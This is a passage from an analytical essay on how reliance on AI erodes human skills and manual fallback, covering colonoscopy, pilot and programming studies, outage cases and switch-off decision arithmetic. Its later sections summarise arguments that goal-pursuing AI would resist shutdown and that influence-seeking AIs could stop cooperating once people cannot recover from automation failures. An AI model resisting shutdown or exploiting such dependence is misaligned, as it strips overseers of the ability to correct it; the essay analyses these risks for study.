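A trial run from 2021 to 2025 tested what happens after doctors lose the software altogether (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, with each doctor working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

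| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Among the experienced doctors, three found more polyps and three found fewer. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but almost all of that remaining gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

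Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If AI mainly makes people less watchful while they have access to it, the effect could fade after they stop using it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

The Norwegian result has its own weaknesses. AI did not help the experienced doctors even while it was on, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The trial also can't rule out a modest loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in the Polish study.

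A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline after clinics adopted AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that such improvement could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

So one study found a worrying result and two did not, and all three looked at the same task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about doctors' skill after AI exposure only in the Polish study. Nobody has tested the thousands of other tasks in medicine this way.

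### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer, and they show that skills within one job can fade at different rates. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation removed. Most could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's state. Without a map display, some didn't know where they were, were unsure which navigation step came next, or failed to notice a broken instrument.

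The pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying were also more likely to have these problems. This resembles the suspicion about the Polish doctors. People who watch a machine may keep their physical skill but lose the habit of asking themselves what is going on.

Pilots' manual flying skills fade without practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. Long-haul pilots may land only a few times a month, so their lower precision could be due to too few landings as much as too much automation.

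Studies of pilots probably make the outlook for AI users seem better than it is. Airlines have to test their pilots in simulators regularly, and pilots who fail can't fly passengers until they pass. Accountants and programmers who use AI every day have no similar test of their unaided skill. Pilots in a study also know that someone is watching, which may make them more alert than they would be five hours into a night flight.

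The pilots' results suggest that when an operation loses its AI, people may still be able to carry out each step but struggle to work out which step to take. A written procedure can help them choose, but only once somebody has correctly recognized the situation.

### Programmers learning something new

Bainbridge worried about later recruits who never had the skill at all. The clearest test is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomized experiment from the AI company Anthropic.

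Researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a set of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two short programs, such as a timer that prints each passing second while other parts run. They then took a quiz without AI.

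The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 7 points, calculated from the reported effect size. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

The group using AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. AI saved so little time because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

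Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The typical participant without AI hit three errors and had to fix them, while the typical AI user hit one. Some of those errors involved the ideas that the quiz tested.

The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI users scored lower at every level of experience. Trained people can therefore become newcomers again when their tools change. A company that adopts new software after its AI systems are in place may never have anyone who learned to run it without AI.

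### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways. The table covers the 24 AI users whom Shen and Tamkin could sort into groups, and its scores come from Anthropic's summary of the experiment.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
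| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. On these figures, half the AI users, as a group, showed no loss of skill. People who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything.

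However, nobody assigned people to these groups, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able already and might have scored well anyway. An employer who orders everyone to ask more questions may not get the same result. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% figure comes from two people.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. Someone who scored 50% might have caught up after a month of using Trio at work, or might have forgotten what they had learned. The assistant was also much weaker than the agents that programmers use in late 2026, which can complete long tasks with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further, which seems likely because users don't have to read the code.

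### Answers, hints and coaching

Larger trials outside programming fit the same pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practiced with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse than them on the exam, which everyone took without the tutor. A second version of the tutor, told to give hints instead of answers, largely avoided the loss.

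AI can also improve unaided skill when the person does the work and the AI comments on it. In a 2026 trial described in the same paper, 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations across most measures, enough to move an average person past about 84% of an untrained group. But as the paper notes, these trials randomly assigned the type of AI tool, not how people thought while using it. It is therefore plausible, but not yet established, that doing the work yourself makes the difference.

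Some of the best evidence against the idea that working with AI weakens unaided skill comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied customer-support workers who received suggested replies from an AI. The workers resolved about 15% more issues an hour, and beginners gained most. When the AI went down unexpectedly, workers who had used it were still faster than before they had it, particularly if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from reading good answers hundreds of times.

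Medical trainees may benefit in a similar way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

The call-center workers had to read each suggestion, decide whether to use it and talk to the customer themselves, whereas the mathematics students could simply copy an answer. If this explains the difference, newer AI agents that handle a whole conversation alone would teach the staff very little, because the staff would not be reading the replies.

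Even when AI use does not weaken skills, it can give managers a false idea of what staff could do in an outage. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI, but not once it was taken away. An employer who counted them as data analysts would have overestimated its fallback capacity.

### Fewer call-center workers and computer science students

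A company can also lose its fallback by losing people. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, reports that global call-center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The firm's records show no year-over-year decline from 2009 until two years ago. Employment has now declined year over year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest decline was the steepest.

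The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused it, but operators want to use them to cut costs. The chief executive of TaskUs, a large outsourcing firm, has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

Contact centers and related businesses in the Philippines are still hiring. They added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The columnist, economist JC Punongbayan, notes that hiring might have been stronger without AI. He also cites a Stanford study of US payrolls, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The study describes this finding as descriptive,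 not causal. If the finding holds up, it matters more for manual fallback than total employment does, because the experienced workers of 2040 will come from today's beginners.

Fewer students are preparing for computing jobs, which are among those most exposed to AI. In fall 2026, enrollment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year US colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programs, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrollment barely changed, so students seem to be choosing other subjects, such as health. These figures are preliminary, with final ones due in January.

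AI is probably one of several reasons. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI in technical fields, the cost of college, and new limits on federal loans for graduate students.

### Why these numbers say little about fallback

A drop in enrollment shrinks the workforce slowly. Suppose programmers work for 35 years and each graduating class is the same size. If every class from now on were 12% smaller, the workforce would be only 3.4% smaller after ten years. If an outage happened next year, there would be almost as many programmers as before, and whether they could still work unaided would depend on their practice rather than on enrollment.

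An average fall of 5.3% in call center staff could mean that every center has lost one worker in 19, or that one center in 19 has closed and the rest are unchanged. Centers that each lost a few workers could still answer most calls without automation, but a company that closed its only center could answer none.

The number of workers also has to be compared with the work they would have to do if the AI failed. Imagine a center where 200 people answer 50 calls each, or 10,000 a day, until an AI takes over 60% of the calls. If the company keeps 190 people, they could still answer 95% of the calls during an outage, assuming they work at their old speed. If it keeps only the 80 it needs on a normal day, they could answer 40%. Keeping 190 means paying 110 people every day who are needed only in an outage, and most managers would be under pressure to cut them. Neither Revelio's figures nor the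 Philippine ones show how many companies have done so.

People who leave may also be available in an emergency, as retired workers were at Norsk Hydro. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-center workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work. They could probably answer phones again with little training, if their new employers could spare them. But they would need access to customer records, and their former employer couldn't safely grant it within an hour.

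Job growth doesn't prove that a fallback exists either, because the total doesn't show how many workers could do the job without AI. If the 60,000 new workers in the Philippines learned the job with AI suggesting every reply, some might struggle without it, while others might do well, like the workers in the outage study.

### A whole team after years of AI

Nobody seems to have tested whether a team could take over an entire operation after relying on AI for years. The experiments tested individuals on one task after an hour or a few months of AI use. The outages and bans that economists have studied were short, and most came when people had been using AI for only a few months. Participants in the experiments also had working computers and complete instructions, unlike staff at Maersk and Delta, who were missing the information they needed.

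Small losses can add up across a team. As long as people still have the records and equipment they need, a rough estimate is:

Fallback capacity = share of staff kept × share of unaided speed kept ÷ growth in workload

Suppose a company keeps 70% of its staff, and they work at 80% of their old unaided speed. Without AI, they can do 56% of the original work. If AI has meanwhile let the company take on twice as many customers, they can do only 28% of the current work. These figures are hypothetical, but the growth in workload is easy to overlook. Even if the company had kept all its staff and their skills, they could do only half of the current work without AI.

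A company could test this directly by switching off the AI in a few randomly chosen departments for several days and counting how much work they finished and how many errors they made. Repeating the test every year would show whether staff were getting worse at working without AI. The test would cost money and might harm customers, so the company would probably start with work that can wait. The Polish clinics have already shown that an organization can switch AI on and off by date during ordinary work.

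In one of the letters about that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly proposed that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. They don't consider all deskilling harmful. A doctor who spends less effort spotting growths may spend more on deciding what to do about them, which they call skill reallocation. They think deskilling becomes dangerous when a hospital fails to preserve the skills people need if the AI is unavailable or wrong.

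Testers would also have to make sure that people weren't using AI when they were supposed to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers in the no-AI group used it anyway. In the second, after explicit warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers got a proper comparison only after they moved to another recruitment platform and recorded people's screens.

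## Whether lost fallback makes AI failures harder to correct

Few companies have switched off an AI to see how their staff manage without it, so most of the evidence on losing an automated system comes from accidents and attacks. The table compares seven of these incidents.

| Case | Safe stop possible? | Share of output run by hand | Time to first manual operation | Time to repair | What was missing |
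|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian electricity companies, 2015 | No, the attackers had already cut the power | Crews restored power, share not reported | About 3 hours at one company | At least 9 weeks | Working remote-control devices |
| Maersk, 2017 | Yes, in port | Unknown (total volume fell 19% in the worst two weeks) | Hours | About 10 days for core systems, 4 to 5 weeks for the rest | Cargo records, phone numbers, an offline copy of the user directory |
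| Norsk Hydro's extrusion plants, 2019 | Yes | About 50% after two days | Two days or less | About 15 weeks until largely normal | Probably the details of customers' orders |
| University of Vermont Medical Center, 2020 | No | Not measured | Same day | 25 to 28 days for patient records, about 10 weeks for everything | Test results on screen, later appointments, chemotherapy plans |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Yes | 8% over five days, 14–19% once crews were working | About 2 days | 5.5 days | A plan, and fuel beyond what was in the tanks |
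| Delta, 2024 | Yes, for planes on the ground | Not published | Not published | 3 days for the crew-tracking tool, 6 until near-normal flights | A reliable record of where crews were |
| US air traffic control, November 2026 | Only for planes on the ground | No departures during the stop | Not published | About 4.5 hours | Reliable radio between controllers and pilots |

Where the timing is known, manual work began within hours or a couple of days, while repair usually took much longer. Staff lacked information more often than skill, but several of these organizations could still call on people who had learned the work before it was computerized. Work that one site could do alone, such as closing a breaker or running a press, held up better than work that depended on a whole network.

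Colonial and the Vermont hospital also switched off undamaged systems as a precaution, even though neither had a good fallback. These decisions are the closest in the table to correcting a faulty AI, because somebody chose the outage.

### Why an AI without goals looks easy to correct

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue a goal over a long time. Such a system has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't reach its goal while off. An AI that handles requests one at a time, with no stake in what happens later, lacks that reason. If it starts making bad decisions, its operator can disconnect it, and engineers can find the fault and install a corrected version.

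Software is also easier to correct than most dangerous technology, because engineers can test a repair on a copy or go back to an earlier version. On this view, society can use imperfect AI and learn from its failures, as airlines learned from crashes. Some failures will do a lot of damage, but people can stop them once they notice them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching a system off is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, but points out that this depends on people identifying the danger in time, reaching the components involved, and interrupting them without creating a greater hazard. An organization can have the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off and still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

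### How a faulty system could stay on

The challenge to the reassuring view does not need a hostile AI:

1. To correct a faulty system, people have to take it out of use, at least for a while.
2. They can afford that only if the work can go on without the system or stop safely.
3. Dependence on the system removes both options.
4. People may therefore leave a faulty system running, even though nothing resists shutdown.

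Dependence here can mean that a hospital cannot read scans without AI, so it has no manual fallback, or that its patients have nowhere else to go, so it cannot stop safely. AI can cause the first problem, but the second often existed before AI, as it did at Vermont's hospital. The argument is therefore most convincing for essential services that could never stop safely and are now losing the people who could do the work by hand.

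*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how AI could remove both options. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI just to keep up, until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. The paper compares this with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But engineers routinely switch off single lines and power stations for repair, because others can carry the load. A society that depended completely on AI could still correct it if people could switch off one part at a time.

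### Christiano on correlated failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI to do what people want), is an early version of the worry about dependence. Its first part describes AI that becomes very good at whatever people can easily measure. For example, police forces might use AI to reduce reported crimes, and eventually achieve this by suppressing complaints. There may be no clear moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong. Countries can still switch off their AI, but some may be deterred because those that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

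In the second part, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures create unfamiliar conditions for other systems, which then fail too. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided people could cope with this "correlated automation failure" unless society had made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on machines.

Christiano assumes that training has produced some AIs that seek influence, and that they stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. In his account, the loss of manual fallback gives these AIs the opportunity to do so. Systems without goals could still fail in a cascade, but people could then repair them without facing powerful opponents.

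In the comments on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that a world with partly aligned AI would not stay that way for long. People would use fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media feeds designed to maximize clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he expected them to lose nearly all control of the future. Christiano was fairly hopeful, and his median outcome was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

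Shulman's reply is persuasive where people can see the harm and have an AI they trust to help fix it. But the ability to reverse a mistake can shrink gradually. A company might still be able to replace its scheduling AI in a week but need a year to replace the one that approves loans.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if no AI tries to take it. In the paper's account, economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, and companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.

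"Anticipatory disinvestment" matters most for manual fallback. Companies and students stop investing in a skill when they expect AI to take it over. This may happen years before AI can do the work, so the capacity for manual fallback could shrink while the AI is still unreliable. The recent fall in US computer science enrollment may be an early example.

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with power, which is different from the ability to work by hand. A country could keep thousands of trained clerks in reserve and still let AI make its important decisions. Voters could also keep control of an AI that nobody could replace, just as they can regulate an electrical grid they couldn't do without.

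*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. It argues that people who own capital would still have income, and that if alignment works, they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. It adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI.

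Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as people changing their minds, organizing and fighting back. He thinks it would be historically unusual for a society to slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition.

The outages partly support Jedlička. Colonial's settlement and Britain's advice on paper plans were attempts to restore some fallback, but both followed sudden, visible failures. A slow loss of skill is easier to miss. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes "capability masking", in which an organization sees the savings from AI while the human ability behind its work declines. A plan to respond later is unsafe if that decline leaves people unable to carry it out.

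*The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives a more extreme warning, based on a mathematical model in which perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. This resembles Bainbridge's final irony. The model also implies that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. That result comes from the equations and is hard to reconcile with experience. The US Navy, for example, brought back celestial navigation within about a decade of dropping it.

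### A switch-off decision in numbers

In an invented example, an AI system produces 100 units of value a day. A fault then starts doing 70 units of damage a day, which leaves a net value of 30.

| | If staff can produce 60 a day by hand | If staff can produce 5 a day by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty system on | 30 | 30 |
| Switch it off | 60 | 5 |
| Better choice that day | Switch off | Leave on |

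The AI doesn't resist in either case. The loss of manual capacity is enough to reverse the decision. With V for the value the system produces, D for the damage and M for manual output, all per day, switching off is better when:

M > V − D

This comparison ignores repair, and the chance to repair the system makes switching it off more attractive. Suppose engineers need ten days to repair the system and can work on it only while it is off. With a manual output of 5 units a day, the company produces 50 units in that time, compared with 300 if it had left the faulty system running. But the repaired system is worth 70 units a day more than the faulty one, so the company makes up the 250 units in less than four days, and a patient manager would switch off even with almost no fallback.

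The argument for leaving the fault running is strongest when repair is very slow or uncertain, or when ten days at 5 would do irreversible harm, since patients who die in those ten days can't benefit from the repaired system. If engineers can repair a copy while the original runs, leaving the system on may be sensible. Even then, the lost fallback leaves the company with 30 a day for ten days when it could have had 60.

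If the damage grows over time, a company that would otherwise refuse to switch off the faulty system will eventually do so. Suppose the damage rises by 5 units a day, so that the system is worth 30 on the first day, 25 on the second and only 5 on the sixth. From the seventh day, even the company that can produce only 5 by hand does better by switching off. By then the fault has done 495 units of damage. The company with the better fallback would have avoided nearly all of it by switching off on the first day.

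#### Acting on a suspicion

A manager often doesn't know whether a system is faulty. If q is the probability that it is, and the manager cares only about the average result, switching off is better when:

q > (V − M) ÷ D

| Damage a day if the fault is real | Probability needed with manual output of 60 | Probability needed with manual output of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 57% | Never worth it |
| 200 | 20% | 48% |
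| 1,000 | 4% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.95% |

At any level of damage, the manager with the poor fallback needs about 2.4 times as high a probability to justify switching off. The difference matters little when the possible damage is enormous. In the bottom row, a chance of about 1% is enough even with almost no fallback. Colonial's chief executive described his own decision this way. The difference matters much more when the damage is moderate and the evidence is unclear, such as when a manager suspects that an AI is turning down the wrong loan applicants.

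The formula also assumes that the manager counts all the damage. If most of it falls on outsiders, the company may get 100 units from the faulty system and only 60 from manual work, and so keep the system running even though it has a good fallback. Outsiders would then need a regulator or a court to make the company stop using it.

Many systems also allow a partial switch-off. Suppose half the damage comes from 5% of the cases, and staff can recognize those cases and do them by hand while the AI handles the rest. The company then gets 100 units of output and 35 of damage, for a net of 65, compared with 60 if it switches the AI off completely and relies on manual work. A small fallback can therefore be valuable, but only if people know which cases cause the most damage.

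### Another AI as the backup

A company may not need a manual fallback if it can return to an earlier version of its AI or send the work to a competitor's. The faulty system goes out of use for a few minutes and the work continues. This is probably the best reply to the argument that losing manual fallback makes AI failures harder to correct, and it should hold for many ordinary faults.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) classifies a company's uses of AI by what could replace the model. A use is substitutable if the company could adopt another model with acceptable effort, degradable if it could go back to manual work or simpler software, and irreducible if neither would work. A company can reduce its dependence on a particular model by designing its software so that engineers can change the model without rebuilding everything around it.

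Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault. Going back one month, for example, would not have removed the error behind the CrowdStrike crash. The supplier must also still offer the old version, and that version must still work with the customer's other software.

A competitor's AI may share a supplier with the original and may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models on multiple-choice questions. In one set, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and one closely related pair agreed 97% of the time.

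When two models were both wrong, they tended to agree more if they came from the same developer or if they were more accurate. A company that buys the two best models available may therefore get models whose errors overlap more than it expects.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found something similar across developers. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. One comparison had only 12 shared wrong answers, and its result was not statistically significant.

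Before choosing a backup model, companies could test whether it gives the same wrong answers as the main one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asks two models each question five times and compares all 25 pairs of answers. If one model gives a certain wrong answer three times and the other gives it twice, 6 of the 25 pairs are shared failures. A company could run the same test on its own past cases.

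These studies used exam-style questions, which are a limited guide to faults in a working business. A backup also only has to be free of the fault that made the company switch, and a bad update from one supplier usually won't affect another's model. Still, Dung and Mai argue more generally that several layers of protection help only to the extent that they don't all fail together. People aren't fully independent of the AI either, since staff who learned a job from its suggestions may have picked up its mistakes.

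### AI that speeds up repair

If engineers using AI can fix a fault in an hour, the company can wait for the repair. In the invented example, switching the system off for an hour when manual output is 5 loses about one unit more than leaving it running with the fault. Fast repair weakens the claim that work must either continue or stop safely, because even essential services can often survive a short interruption.

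AI speeds up some repairs much more than others. It can search code for an error quickly, but somebody still has to deliver and install a new communication device in a Ukrainian substation. Engineers also need time to test a fix, and rushed security patches reportedly caused some of the November 2026 outages. A company that relies on AI for repairs should check that its repair tools don't run on the system that might fail.

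Repair can't begin until somebody notices a problem, so an AI that can fix a fault in an hour is of little use if nobody notices the fault for a year.

### Manual skills that people gave up safely

Telephone companies once employed operators to connect calls by hand. Hardly anyone could do that job now, and no country could hire enough people to connect today's calls, but the loss has caused no disaster. People have also given up hand weaving and most long division, so losing a manual skill doesn't have to make a technology impossible to correct.

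The telephone network stayed correctable for other reasons. Engineers could replace one exchange while the rest kept working, and a caller who reached the wrong person knew immediately. People lost the skill of connecting calls but could still check the result. Checking an AI's work can be harder. A patient can't tell whether an AI missed a growth on a scan, and a doctor who checks the AI's reading needs much the same skill as one who reads the scan alone.

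Kulveit and colleagues similarly note that calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide which sum to do and what the answer meant, whereas AI can increasingly make those decisions too. If AI does make them, the history of calculators and telephone exchanges is less reassuring.

The outages also did limited harm. Attacks on hospitals probably led to some patients' deaths, but none of these failures came close to threatening a whole society, even though some of the organizations were badly prepared.

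But the losses stayed limited partly because competing shipping lines and neighboring hospitals could take on some of the work. A fault in a widely used AI could affect those shipping lines and hospitals too, at the same time. Shelby points out that one company can't see how many others depend on the same supplier. A regulator could collect that information.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an extreme case in which AI runs a fully automated world and then stops working. People can't operate the factories and must rebuild with their own labor. Whether this would threaten humanity's survival depends on the state of the world at the time. The outages are weak evidence of how likely such a scenario is, because each left most of the world working normally.

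### Wrong but still running

People usually notice an outage, but a system that keeps producing wrong answers can appear to be working normally. Shelby gives the example of a bank whose AI decides who gets credit. When the bank starts serving a new group of customers, the AI's judgments gradually become less accurate for them. The service is "continuously available and continuously wrong", and monitoring that checks only availability shows no problem because the AI still answers every application on time.

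An AI system that is wrong but still running is harder to correct than one that has crashed. A crash forces staff to manage without the system, whether or not they are ready. If it is still running, a manager has to choose to shut it down and take the blame for the disruption. The harm from leaving it on may fall on thousands of people who don't know that the AI made a mistake.

Switching off a faulty AI system may not end the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that other people and systems may already have acted on the wrong outputs. A bank that replaces its credit AI still has to find the applicants it wrongly turned down, which requires records and people who can judge the cases again.

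#### Checking needs fewer people than doing

A company can look for silent errors by having skilled people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. If a fault makes the AI wrong in 3% of cases, the chance that n checks include no error is:

0.97ⁿ

With 20 checks, the chance of missing the fault is 54%. With 100, it is about 5%. If the AI decides 10,000 cases a day, 100 checks cover 1% of them. A company could therefore lose nearly all its ability to do the work by hand and still notice when the AI goes wrong.

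However, the checkers need to be good at recognizing errors. If they recognize only half of them, the chance of missing the fault in 100 checks rises to 22%. They also need regular practice, which checking provides. A second AI can check far more cases at lower cost, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, so people should do some of the checks.

Shelby recommends that companies also decide in advance how inaccurate a system may become before they treat it as failed and use the fallback. That makes it harder for a manager to keep postponing the decision. But if a company has let its manual process decay, the fallback exists only in its records, and a manager who notices the fault still faces the choice between 30 and 5.

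#### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon, an accounting system that Britain's Post Office introduced in 1999, stayed in use despite its faults, although it had no AI and no goals. Software errors made money appear to be missing from some branches, and courts convicted hundreds of people who ran them, largely based on Horizon's figures. Branch managers had few ways to check those figures independently.

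For years the main obstacle to correction was the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable, which had little to do with manual fallback. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs had caused errors in branch accounts. Even then, the Post Office could not simply switch the system off, because thousands of branches needed it to serve customers. Its project to build a replacement ran late, and in 2025 it was still using a later version of Horizon.
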